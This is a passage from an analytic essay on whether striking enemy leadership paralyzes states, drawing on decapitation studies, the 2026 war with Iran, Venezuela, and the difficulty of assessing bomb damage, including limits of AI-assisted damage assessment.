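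A state can reverse its policy without losing its leader, and a regime can collapse without a unified government taking over. Japan reversed its policy completely in 1945, but the emperor remained head of state, a condition that Smith (2026), in *Regime Change from the Sky*, considers pivotal in the decision to surrender. Serbia gave up Kosovo in June 1999 under Slobodan Milosevic, who stayed in power until October 2000. In Libya, the regime collapsed in 2011, but rival militias and governments then divided the country.

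A pause can even prevent a change of policy, because a government that can't send orders can't tell its army to stop fighting.

### What the comparative studies found

The best statistical evidence about states comes from assassinations. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, studied attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used a weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. They compared countries whose leaders died with those whose leaders survived, reasoning that luck largely decides whether a bullet or bomb kills its target. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts and, on weaker evidence, to shorten large wars.

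These results give Warden little support, although they show that individual leaders matter. A rise of 13 points still leaves most autocracies in place. The study also covers all kinds of assassins, and people may react differently when a foreign air force kills their ruler during a war.

*Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer 2001), a RAND study of attacks by states, compared cases from the Second World War onward, including direct attacks on leaders, coups, rebellions and invasions. Direct attacks seldom killed the leader or produced the policy the attacker wanted, and some had harmful side effects. Because so many of them missed, the study is better evidence of how hard leaders were to kill than of what happens after a leader is killed.

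Research on armed groups is more extensive and more divided:

- Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader to death or capture. She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Groups that lost leaders did not collapse more often than other groups, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient.
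- Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 campaigns. After a success, governments were more likely to win, wars were more likely to end and violence was more likely to fall.
- Bryan Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. He used survival analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a group will end at a given age. Losing a leader made groups much more likely to end, but the effect halved within about ten years of a group's founding and could vanish after about 20.

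Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose there are 100 strong groups and 100 weak ones. Over a few years, 10 percent of the strong groups and 60 percent of the weak ones would collapse anyway, and losing a leader raises either figure by 10 percentage points. Governments worry most about strong groups, so they try to kill the leaders of 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones. Half of the attempts against each kind succeed.

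| What happened to the leader | Groups | Groups that collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Survived an attempt | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Faced no attempt | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All leaders who survived | 150 | 60 (40%) |

In this example, 30 percent of groups that lost their leaders collapse, compared with 20 percent of groups whose leaders survived an attempt, and that 10-point gap is the true effect of killing leaders. Killing leaders seems to backfire if the comparison is with all other groups, 40 percent of which collapse. Jordan's comparison resembles this one, while Johnston compares successful attempts with failed ones. Johnston's method is better if luck decides which attempts succeed, but it overstates the effect of killing leaders if badly run groups also guard their leaders badly.

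How long researchers follow a group after it loses its leader also affects their results. Price found that only about 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, so a two-year test misses the groups that ended later. A longer period includes more of them, but it also makes it more likely that something other than the loss of the leader ended the group.

Even if Johnston and Price are right about armed groups, their results may not apply to states. Price argues that terrorist groups depend on their leaders and have difficulty replacing them because the groups are violent, secret and held together by shared values. A state can publish its rules of succession, train deputies openly and keep paying its soldiers whoever is in charge. The Islamic Republic of Iran was also almost 47 years old when it lost its leader, far beyond the age at which Price found that removing leaders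 had an effect on terrorist groups.

### How Iran kept fighting

The American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had led Iran since 1989, and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that the strikes also injured Khamenei's son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife and son.

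Iran fired back the same day, so the loss of the supreme leader did not keep its missile crews from acting.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that protects Iran's political system, had prepared for such an attack. In a March explainer, Al-Monitor (2026) describes its structure as a "mosaic" in which each commander had a line of named replacements and every unit could operate independently on set plans. Israel had killed some of the Guards' top commanders in 2025, and the strikes killed many others early in the war, but experienced officers took their places.

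Naming replacements in advance makes it harder for an attacker to leave a post empty. Suppose a post has a commander and three named replacements, and an attacker has a 70 percent chance of killing each of them. The chance of killing all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. For five such posts, the chance of leaving every one empty is less than one in a thousand. This assumes that the officers are in different places. If they all attend the same meeting, one strike could kill them all.

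A unit following set plans can fight without headquarters, but it can't easily take part in a new plan, and it may keep attacking after the government wants it to stop.

Iran also had a rule for replacing the supreme leader. A council of three officials took over until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 senior clerics, could choose a successor. Only the constitution had brought these three together, according to Middle East Institute's *After Khamenei, Iran enters its most uncertain transition since 1979*. Mojtaba Khamenei took office on 8 March. In his first statement, which state television broadcast four days later, he promised to fight on and keep the Strait of Hormuz shut, according to The Financial Express' *Iran vows to keep Strait of Hormuz closed* (2026).

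Iran had no supreme leader for eight days, but it never stopped fighting. Any pause in coordination did not amount to strategic paralysis.

### Where the strikes did disrupt Iran

The clearest signs of damage are in Iran's diplomacy. In late April, The Star's *Who is making decisions in Iran* (2026) described a system that was "functioning, but not coherently directed". The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, was active in negotiations without clear authority to conduct them. StrategyPage's *Iranian Dispersed Leadership* cites a senior official from Pakistan, which was helping to arrange the peace talks. The official, who had been briefed on the talks, said Iran was painfully slow to respond and seemed to have no single command structure. Iranian leaders also disagreed about what to offer. *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas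 Araqchi pressing for diplomacy while generals opposed concessions.

This looks like partial paralysis, but it also hurt the attackers. They wanted an agreement, and it is hard to negotiate one with a government that can't decide who speaks for it.

The fighting required less central direction. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center argue that the United States won a war of destruction but lost a war of disruption. Iran gave up the high altitudes and used cheap drones and missiles near the surface to make the strait too dangerous for shipping. The threat of Iranian strikes also pushed American aircraft carriers, stealth fighters and refueling planes farther away. From there they could still bomb Iran but couldn't constantly guard a 21-mile-wide strait where a drone could reach a tanker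 within minutes.

Threatening ships also takes much less coordination than invading, because each crew along the coast can attack passing ships on its own. An enemy too disorganized for a large offensive may still be able to threaten ships, just as Patton's Third Army could have held its ground without fuel.

### A new leader and a harder policy

Iran's policy changed after Ali Khamenei's death, but mostly not in the ways the attackers wanted. In a statement at the end of April, Mojtaba Khamenei implied that Iran would keep its nuclear program and might charge ships to use the Strait of Hormuz (Hallam, 2026, *Khamenei pledges new Strait of Hormuz 'management'*).

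The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June that was supposed to end the war. That month, President Trump said the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of Iranian leaders, and called the third "very rational", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). But talks in Doha ended on 1 July without visible progress toward a lasting peace, and Iran planned to impose tolls after a free period ended in mid-August, The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports. On 7 July, Iran fired on three commercial ships, according to an American official cited in Brown and Harvey's *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver after alleged attack on vessels* (2026). Within days Trump declared the ceasefire over, although talks continued, according to The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of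 Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). He announced another round of strikes on 2 August.

Nobody can know what Ali Khamenei would have done if he had lived. The war gave any Iranian leader new reasons to use the strait, so the harder policy may have resulted more from the fighting than from the change of leader. Still, the strike did not produce a successor willing to accept American terms.

### Who governs Iran in December 2026

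Mojtaba Khamenei had still not appeared in public by early December. He had missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July and had not even sent a written message, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).

Accounts of Mojtaba Khamenei's power changed between August and November. *Mojtaba Khamenei's latest power move* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that he reshaped the top military command in August. He also chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had led the Guards during the Iran-Iraq War, to run the Supreme National Security Council. But in November, Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions.

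On 5 December, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said of the Guards, "They are calling the shots," and suggested that they could remove Khamenei if they chose. He gave no evidence. The same day, Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, argued instead that Khamenei was consolidating power and that Rezaei's rise showed the growing influence of hardliners close to him. Stephen N R (2026), in *‘They are calling the shots’*, notes that the same appointments could mean either that the security establishment was gaining power or that Khamenei was ruling through men he trusted.

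In both assessments, the regime survived and someone in Tehran can make decisions and carry them out. The assessments differ on who could agree to end the war.

On 4 December, Iran's top security official said there would be no exceptions to its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which include an end to fighting throughout the region, the release of frozen Iranian money and the lifting of the American naval blockade. By then the blockade had redirected 163 ships. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that American forces also said they had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf in recent months, so Iran had not closed the strait completely. But International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported on 3 December that Iran's attacks were increasing and had disabled some ships.

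### Venezuela

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States had removed another head of state. On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and the ruling party and the military leadership stayed in place. Rodríguez condemned the raid but soon began working with Washington, especially on oil sales.

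Venezuela's regime did not collapse, but its policy changed. Trump compared the wars with Venezuela and Iran on 3 December, writing that "We won the war in Venezuela in one day" and that the blockade was defeating Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. If cooperation on oil counts as winning, paralyzing the Venezuelan government would have made winning harder, because the United States needed a working government to deliver that cooperation.

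Warden's imaginary drug cartel explains the difference between Venezuela and Iran better than his ring diagram does. Its boss gives up one market because he can keep the rest of his business. Rodríguez and her colleagues could likewise keep their positions if they cooperated, and Trump had publicly threatened her with a worse fate than Maduro's if she did not. Iran's leaders had less reason to think that concessions would save them. Just Security argues that killing Khamenei on the opening night used up the campaign's greatest leverage before bargaining began and signaled to his successors that the regime's survival was at stake.

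The two cases differed in many other ways. Venezuela could not close a waterway vital to the world's oil supply, and the raid there was not part of a long bombing campaign. The comparison therefore can't show that smaller demands would have worked on Iran, but it shows that removing a leader can change a state's policy without paralyzing the state.

### Stoil's case for starting at the outer ring

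Jacob Stoil, a historian at the US Army War College, thinks that Warden's rings may still describe Iran, but that their order of importance depends on the kind of state. In War Room's *Warden's Five Rings and Regime Change in Iran*, he writes that the opening strike may have caused temporary paralysis but did not bring victory or end the regime.

Stoil distinguishes fragile states from robust ones. In a fragile state, security forces have little loyalty to the system, subordinates can't take the initiative, and nobody has organized a succession. A state that depends on one charismatic leader can also be fragile. Killing a fragile state's leader might paralyze it, as Warden expected. Iran is robust because it has loyal security forces in every city and rural district that can suppress protests locally. Many Iranians want the regime gone, but they expect the repression to continue, so they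 don't risk an uprising.

Stoil concludes that an attacker who wants to bring down Iran's regime should reverse Warden's order and start with the outermost ring, which includes police as well as soldiers. Aircraft would attack the local units of the Revolutionary Guards, the police and the Basij, a militia that helps suppress dissent. If these units became too weak or frightened to control the streets, people might begin to challenge them, and a few successful protests could encourage others. He calls this strategy an "air power insurgency".

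Stoil's diagnosis fits the evidence well, but his remedy is much less certain to work. Warden expected a few hundred vital targets, whereas Stoil's plan targets small units spread across the country, many of them among the people who are supposed to rise up. Bombing those units would probably kill civilians, and Pape found that people under bombardment tend to blame the attacker. Even if local control failed, someone would have to take power, and Smith finds dissent in Iran but no organized opposition able to seize and hold the country.

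Stoil also describes a slower way for a robust regime to fall. It could run short of money to reward its supporters while spending more and more on repression, until it becomes fragile. The American blockade may test this idea. If the blockade eventually brings down the regime, an attack on organic essentials will have made a later attack on the leadership effective, again reversing Warden's default order.

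### Whether the attack followed Warden at all

A defender of Warden could say that the campaign against Iran owed more to Israeli practice than to his theory. Israel has killed the leaders of hostile organizations for decades, and it killed many senior Iranian commanders in June 2025. Warden wanted to stop a whole system by attacking many of its parts, and in his theory an attack on leadership did not have to kill anyone. The first American strikes on Iran fell mainly on two of his five rings, leadership at the center and fielded forces at the outer edge.

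Israel's killing of Hezbollah's leaders has had mixed results. In 1992 Israel killed the group's leader, Abbas Musawi. His successor, Hassan Nasrallah, built Hezbollah into a much stronger force over the next three decades. Israel killed Nasrallah in September 2024, and Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months later. By then Israel had also killed many other commanders, sabotaged the group's communications and sent troops into Lebanon, so Nasrallah's death may only partly explain the ceasefire.

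This defense shows that Iran was not a complete test of the five rings, because the campaign initially left most of Iran's electricity and transport alone. But it does not justify the claim that leadership is normally the best place to begin. On the first day, the attackers killed Iran's most important leader and struck its command systems at the same time, yet Iran still fought as an organized state.

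### Whether the attackers failed to follow up

A third explanation is that the opening attack worked but the attackers failed to follow it up. Just Security argues that the United States and Israel at first acted faster than Iran could respond, but had no further operation ready to turn the confusion into a lasting gain. Air Force doctrine offers the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a contrast. Early attacks on Iraq's leadership and security infrastructure allowed coalition forces to strike the Republican Guard more quickly, and they were ready to take advantage.

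Smith makes a similar argument from Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011, where local forces advanced as aircraft weakened their opponents. Iran had no such force, and the United States did not send one. This convincingly explains why the regime stayed in power, but on this account an attack on leaders is only a way of helping an army. Pape's hammer and anvil describes that kind of victory better than Warden's rings do.

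The most intense bombing lasted about six weeks. The attackers struck the most valuable targets first and had few known ones left by July. Some supporters of the campaign might say instead that it ended too soon, but their argument is incomplete without an account of what more bombing would have hit and how soon Iran should have given in.

### What separates the cases

Stoil's conditions are more useful when each is matched to a particular effect of losing leaders. Delegated authority should shorten a pause, because units can act before new orders arrive. Succession rules should prevent a long struggle over who gives those orders. Loyal security forces should prevent collapse, because they can keep control while the leadership recovers.

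| Case | Succession | Security forces | Ground threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2026 | New leader within eight days | Stayed loyal | None | Regime survived and hardened its policy |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Vice president took over | Accepted the new president | None after the raid | Regime survived and changed its policy |
| Iraq, 2003 | Power depended on Saddam Hussein | Many deserted | Invading army | Regime fell |
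| Libya, 2011 | No settled rule | Split | Rebels | Regime fell |

The two regimes that collapsed, Saddam Hussein's in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya, did so before their leaders were captured or killed, so removing the leaders did not cause the collapse. American forces captured Hussein eight months after they took Baghdad, and Libyan rebels killed Gaddafi two months after they entered Tripoli.

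The loyalty of the security forces best distinguishes the regimes that survived from those that fell. But both regimes that fell also faced an advancing army, and soldiers may desert because they are losing, so these four cases can't show whether disloyalty or the advancing army caused the collapse.

None of the three conditions explains why Venezuela changed its policy in the direction the United States wanted and Iran did not. Both countries had a successor ready and security forces that followed the successor. The likelier explanation is that Venezuela's successor stood to keep more by giving in than Iran's did.

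American doctrine partly accepts these limits. According to Just Security's summary of the doctrine, attacking leaders works best against one charismatic, authoritarian figure who is hard to replace, or against a rigid hierarchy whose leaders and their replacements are easy to find. The summary also warns that the United States has often spared enemy leaders so that someone would be left to make peace. Iran had an authoritarian leader, but it turned out to have a replacement and an organization that could work without him.

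### What evidence would settle it

Iranian military records from 28 February to 8 March would be the best evidence of whether the strike paralyzed the state. If units only carried out prewar plans, the strike may have broken central control even though the fighting continued. If they quickly received new orders and changed targets together, central control survived. Records of later ceasefires would also help, because a government that can start attacks but not stop them has lost part of its control.

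Researchers could test the conditions by rating countries before anyone attacks them. They would record who can legally succeed the leader, which commanders can act alone and whether security forces have obeyed orders in past crises. They could then see which ratings predicted what happened when leaders died, including by accident or illness. There was a small example in Iran before the war, in May 2024, when President Ebrahim Raisi died in a helicopter crash. His first vice president took over, and voters elected a new president within two months. Raisi was not the supreme leader, but the transition showed that Iran could follow its succession rules under pressure.

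## Whether an attacker can tell that an enemy is paralyzed

During a war, an attacker has to judge whether the enemy can still act as a whole before deciding whether to keep bombing, send in troops or offer terms. Iranian military records may one day show whether the strikes of February 2026 broke central control, but an attacker can't wait for them. The paralysis that Warden's theory aims for is unusually hard to detect because its main sign is that the enemy stops acting, whereas an army that has lost a battle can be seen retreating or surrendering.

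### Three stages of damage assessment

American doctrine divides battle damage assessment (BDA) into three stages. Analysts first estimate the physical damage to a target, then how much of its function the target has lost, and finally how that loss affects the larger system it served. Planners using effects-based operations (EBO) looked mostly to this last stage for their measures of effectiveness.

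Suppose a bomb hits an air defense headquarters. A photograph can show the hole in the roof, but not whether the staff had already left or whether spare radios in the basement still work, so for the second stage analysts need other evidence, such as intercepted messages. For the third stage, they need to know whether another headquarters has taken over, and whether the air defenses as a whole fight worse than they would have without the strike. They have to estimate that difference, because they can't observe how the defenses would have fought if the bomb hadn't hit. Findings about whether the headquarters works also go out of date sooner than findings about physical damage, since it may be working again by evening with the hole still in its roof.

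In 1991 the formal reports did not reach the third stage. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation of the air campaign by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes three kinds of report from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Phase I reports gave a first indication of whether bombs had hit. Phase II reports described the damage in more detail, including any effect on the target's function that analysts could infer from images. Phase III reports drew on every available source but still covered one target at a time. To judge the campaign as a whole, commanders relied partly on a running total of targets.

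### What the totals measured in 1991

The DIA wrote 986 phase III reports on 432 strategic targets. GAO took the last wartime report on each target and called the attack fully successful only if the target no longer worked and the DIA saw no need to strike it again. By that standard, attacks on 229 targets, or 53 percent, succeeded. GAO counted unclear results as failures, so the true share may have been higher. But GAO could match assessments to only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the main database of strikes, and these were the targets that had most interested commanders rather than a random sample.

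The larger problem is that the scores say little about what happened to each system.

| Type of target | Attacks rated fully successful | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 13 of 23 (57%) | Generating capacity fell from about 9,500 megawatts to about 1,000 |
| Command and communications | 73 of 128 (57%) | Saddam Hussein could still direct many of his forces |
| Oil | 9 of 24 (38%) | Refining almost stopped, but army units had fuel for weeks or months |
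| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 16 of 21 (76%) | The nuclear program survived almost intact |

Electricity and command received the same score, although the electrical system nearly collapsed and the command system kept working. Nuclear targets received the highest score but were the worst failure, because American intelligence had found less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear facilities. If a country has 100 facilities and an attacker knows of 15 and destroys 12, the attacker will record 80 percent success while 88 facilities remain.

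Analysts could measure electricity in megawatts, but they had no comparable unit for leadership, the ring Warden cared about most. GAO found no agreed standard for how many communication lines had to fail before Iraq's command counted as "disrupted", or for what it would mean to isolate Hussein from his people. It cites the U.S. Air Force survey's conclusion that the evidence did not allow "even a rough quantitative estimate" of how much the strikes had disrupted Baghdad's communications. Planners had little chance of making such an estimate during the war if a large official study could not produce one two years afterward.

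Iraq's air defenses gave clearer evidence because their crews kept fighting. In the last eight days of the air war they launched about 151 surface-to-air missiles, but only two destroyed or damaged an aircraft. Crews were firing the radar-guided missiles without guidance. An analyst would have had to count hits rather than launches to see that this still-active defense could no longer do its main job. Although the attack had broken up the system, its guns and heat-seeking missiles remained dangerous at low altitude, and Iraq shot down 11 aircraft in the last three days of the war.

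### Counting tanks and launchers

Tanks ought to be much easier to assess than a government, since they are large and analysts can photograph them. The count of destroyed tanks also mattered, because one rough goal was to destroy half of Iraq's ground equipment from the air before the ground attack began.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* says the House Armed Services Committee found in 1993 that General Schwarzkopf's staff had overestimated how many tanks aircraft destroyed in three Republican Guard divisions before the ground war. The staff's estimate was 388. Later analysis of photographs from U-2 spy planes showed that this was at least 100 percent too high, and perhaps 134 percent, so the true number was between about 166 and 194.

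Part of the trouble was that the rule for counting kills changed during the war. Army intelligence officers at first accepted 75 percent of the kills claimed by pilots of the A-10, an attack aircraft with no gun camera to confirm them. CIA officials who had access to satellite photographs complained that the claims were far too high, and by the end of the war the official count included only a third of them. The Army had the job of counting because its soldiers would have to face whatever tanks survived. But the committee, quoted in Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993), found that the Army "had little idea of how to do this" and that nobody had written any doctrine for it. The committee called the tank count the intelligence agencies' greatest failure of the war.

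Later studies did not fully settle how many Iraqi tanks aircraft had destroyed. GAO reports that the CIA identified tanks that never moved from their air campaign positions to the areas of ground fighting, and credited aircraft with all 1,135 of them, or 43 percent of the 2,665 tanks in 12 divisions. That method also credits aircraft with tanks that had broken down or that their crews had abandoned. An Army intelligence center examined 163 tanks on the ground and found that the Iraqis had abandoned 78 of them intact or blown them up themselves. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from aircraft.

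The two studies partly measured different things, so the second may not weaken the case for air power as much as it seems to. A tank whose crew has fled the bombing is useless to its army even if it is undamaged. Analysts should count that tank as lost if they want to know whether the army can fight, but not if they want to know how well the bombs worked.

Damage to mobile missile launchers was even harder to assess. Coalition aircraft and special forces reported destroying about 100 of Iraq's Scud launchers, but postwar analysts estimated that Iraq had only about 36, according to the newsletter writer secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. Almost all the reported kills appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles, and the DIA could not confirm that American aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The coalition did destroy or neutralize 64 fixed launch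 positions in western Iraq, but Iraq never tried to use them.

The Allies had made a similar mistake in the Second World War. They found 96 large launch sites for German V-1 flying bombs in France and bombed them so thoroughly that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans switched to small, camouflaged sites and launched an average of just over 80 V-1s a day in the summer of 1944. The Allies had assessed the damage to the large sites correctly, but the Germans had abandoned that system.

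These errors had limited consequences in 1991 because the coalition was much stronger than Iraq, but they still count against Warden's confidence that precision had made war predictable. Precision can also make assessment harder, since a guided weapon may destroy a tank and leave only a small entry hole. The political scientist Daryl Press, whom secretaryrofdefenserock cites, notes that Iraqi troops learned to put wreckage beside working vehicles to make them look destroyed.

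### What silence proves

An enemy that stops firing may be paralyzed, hiding, or saving its weapons for a better moment. Iraq fired 49 Scuds in the first ten days of its missile campaign and only 39 in the remaining thirty. But the rate recovered in the last two weeks of the war, so an attacker who took the lull for paralysis would have been wrong.

It can be hard to tell whether even a single radar has been disabled. Antiradiation missiles find a radar by following its signal. If the signal stops, the missile may have hit, or the operator may have switched the radar off. In July 1993, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Navy research center was still asking contractors for new ways to assess these missiles' effects as they happened.

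Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much silence should change an attacker's mind. Suppose the attacker thinks before looking that there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy is paralyzed. A paralyzed enemy has a 90 percent chance of being silent. An enemy that is not paralyzed has a 50 percent chance of being silent, because it may be hiding or waiting. The chance of paralysis, given silence, is then

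(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.44

In 100 such wars, the enemy would be paralyzed in 30 and silent in 27 of those. It would also be silent in 35 of the 70 wars in which it was not paralyzed. Of the 62 silent enemies, 27, or 44 percent, would be paralyzed. Paralysis is therefore more likely when the enemy is silent, but still less likely than not.

If the enemy is active instead, the estimate falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 35), or about 8 percent. So in this example, activity is much stronger evidence against paralysis than silence is for it.

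The answer also depends heavily on what the attacker believed at the start. A planner who was 70 percent sure that the plan would paralyze the enemy will be 81 percent sure after the same silence. So two officers can look at the same quiet front and reach opposite conclusions without either reasoning badly. This is a reason to have someone other than the plan's author estimate the starting probability.

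Waiting longer helps less than it seems to, because the days of silence may share a cause. If each day's silence were independent evidence, ten silent days would raise the estimated probability of paralysis from 30 percent to more than 99 percent. But an enemy that has decided to hide for two weeks will be silent on all ten days, so the days after the first add nothing and the estimate stays at 44 percent. The correct estimate will usually lie between these two figures, because hiding gets harder as the attacker advances or the enemy's supplies run down.

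### When neither side can see the damage

An attack on the leadership ring's communications makes it harder for the enemy to give orders, but also harder for the attacker to tell whether it is still giving them. Intercepted orders are some of the best evidence that a headquarters still works. If the enemy loses its radios and telephone lines and turns to couriers, the attacker can no longer listen, and cannot easily tell whether the orders have stopped or are only being sent another way.

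The enemy's leaders lose information too, as Warden believed Saddam Hussein had on the first morning of the war. A ruler who hears nothing from a division has to guess, as the attacker does, whether it has been destroyed or only cut off from communication. Officers who get a message through may also play down their losses to protect themselves. The ruler may therefore keep fighting because he thinks he still has an army, while the attacker waits for him to surrender.

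An attacker could leave one communications channel open so that the leader can learn what he has lost and order his forces to stop. The attacker could also listen to that channel. But the leader can use it to organize resistance, so the attacker has to accept less paralysis in exchange for a better chance of a settlement. Warden's remedy, sending the enemy accurate reports of the damage, avoids this trade-off but works only if the leader believes reports from his attacker.

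The enemy can add to the confusion deliberately, for instance by switching off its own electricity, as Szafranski suggested in Schneider and Grinter's book.

### Iran's nuclear sites and missiles

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months. CIA Director John Ratcliffe answered that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years.

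Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* (2025), an opinion article hostile to the leaked assessment, compares it to the 1991 intelligence dispute over tank kills. The comparison supports the assessment more than it supports the article's case against it, because later photographs showed that those who doubted the tank claims were right.

The estimates of months and years may not have contradicted each other. Rebuilding the same underground plants could take years, while a smaller effort using surviving equipment and uranium might take months. Satellites could photograph the holes above Fordow, but the centrifuges that enriched uranium were deep inside a mountain. The effect on the whole program also depended on Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which international inspectors could no longer verify, and on what Iran decided to do next. Analysts who agreed about the visible damage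 could therefore still differ by years in their estimates of the delay.

The 2026 dispute over Iran's missiles was about numbers, which should have been easier to compare. Trump told reporters that perhaps 18 or 19 percent of Iran's missile capability remained. secretaryrofdefenserock cites a *Washington Post* report of 7 May by Warren Strobel, John Hudson and Ellen Nakashima on a confidential CIA assessment. The assessment found that Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles and 75 percent of its mobile launchers. Iran had also reopened nearly all its underground missile stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished building some new ones, according to the assessment. Five days later, Adam Entous, Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan reported in *The New York Times* that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

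If the CIA was right about the launchers, their destruction explains only a small part of the 86 percent drop in Iran's ballistic missile fire that General Caine had reported on 4 March. Some crews were probably hiding or saving missiles, and others may have been unable to reach weapons behind blocked tunnel entrances. A missile in a blocked tunnel could be unusable in March but available again by May, so a low estimate of what Iran could fire and a high estimate of what it owned could both have been right for a time. The attacks had suppressed much of the missile force without destroying it, but no one could have determined that from the fall in launches alone.

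The CIA's figures are also uncertain, because they come from a leak, describe one moment, and nobody has checked them on the ground. The newsletter adds that nobody outside government knows how much of the bombing went toward launchers. The survival of three-quarters of the launchers might mean that they were very hard to hit, or that the attackers spent most of their effort elsewhere. But Iran was still attacking ships in December, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that four-fifths of its missile capability was gone for good.

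### What AI improves and what it cannot see

AI is most useful for assessing strike damage, which was the slowest part of the 1991 system. Planners became so frustrated with late reports that they judged many strikes from the attacking aircraft's video. The video was a poor substitute, since GAO found that about a third of the hits that F-117 units reported lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. GAO considers timely and accurate damage assessment crucial to using expensive guided weapons efficiently.

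Software can compare images of thousands of places before and after an attack, pick out the places that have changed and match them with radio or radar signals from the same area. An analyst who would once have checked a site every few days can ask for an alert whenever trucks return to it. This should make it much easier to assess physical damage and somewhat easier to assess whether a target still functions. It could also allow analysts to cover hundreds more targets, as many as went unassessed in 1991.

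In the silence example, better detection reduces the chance that an enemy who is only hiding will seem silent. Suppose AI finds enough small signs of activity to lower that chance from 50 percent to 20 percent. Silence would then raise the estimate of paralysis from 30 percent to 66 percent, instead of 44 percent. There would still be about one chance in three that the enemy can act.

More data helps less when all the sources tend to make the same mistakes. If three sensors each have a 20 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a launcher, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If any decoy that fools one sensor fools them all, the chance is still 20 percent. Cameras also can't see inside a mountain, and a picture of an undamaged headquarters doesn't show whether anyone still follows its orders.

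An AI system that chooses targets can repeat its mistakes when it assesses the damage from an attack. If its records wrongly list a building as a barracks, an image of the ruins will seem to confirm that the attack destroyed a barracks. Checking the result against the same records cannot reveal the error, so the assessment needs a separate source.

AI is weakest at the third stage because it has few examples to learn from. Developers can collect huge numbers of pictures of damaged buildings, but there are very few wars in which anyone later established whether a state was paralyzed, on which day, and for how long. Software trained on the wartime tank counts of 1991 would learn to overcount, and software trained on quiet enemies would learn little unless someone knew which of them had been hiding.

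### Tests that are hard to fake

An enemy's failure to respond is much better evidence of paralysis than general silence if a working enemy would almost certainly have acted. Suppose the attacker threatens a place the enemy badly needs, and nearby units do nothing. If a paralyzed enemy would fail to respond 90 percent of the time and a working one only 10 percent, the chance of paralysis rises from 30 percent to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent.

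The enemy may know what the attacker is watching for, so each test also has to allow for deception.

| What to watch | Sign of paralysis | How an enemy could fake it | What the fake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise threat | Nearby units do not help | Order them to stay put | Possible loss of the threatened place |
| Repairs | Vital damage stays unrepaired while crews fix minor damage | Leave visible damage alone and repair hidden sites | Use of the visible sites |
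| Supplies | Some units run out while their neighbors have plenty | Move supplies secretly in small loads | Slower deliveries |
| Missile fire | Units fire at unrelated targets at odd times | Break up attacks on purpose | Weaker attacks |
| A ceasefire | Some units keep firing after leaders order them to stop | Tell those units privately to continue | Trust in later negotiations |

The best tests for paralysis are ones where faking it would harm the enemy nearly as much as actual paralysis. A commander who pretends to be unable to defend a vital bridge may lose it. An unrepaired crater in a runway that nobody needs is very weak evidence of paralysis, because leaving it there does the enemy no harm.

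Each test can also give the wrong result when the enemy is not trying to deceive the attacker. Regular missile fire may come from units that are only following prewar plans. A government may ignore a threatened town because it has decided the town is not worth defending. The attacker therefore has to know what the enemy values, which requires the knowledge of politics and society that Warden left to later rounds of analysis.

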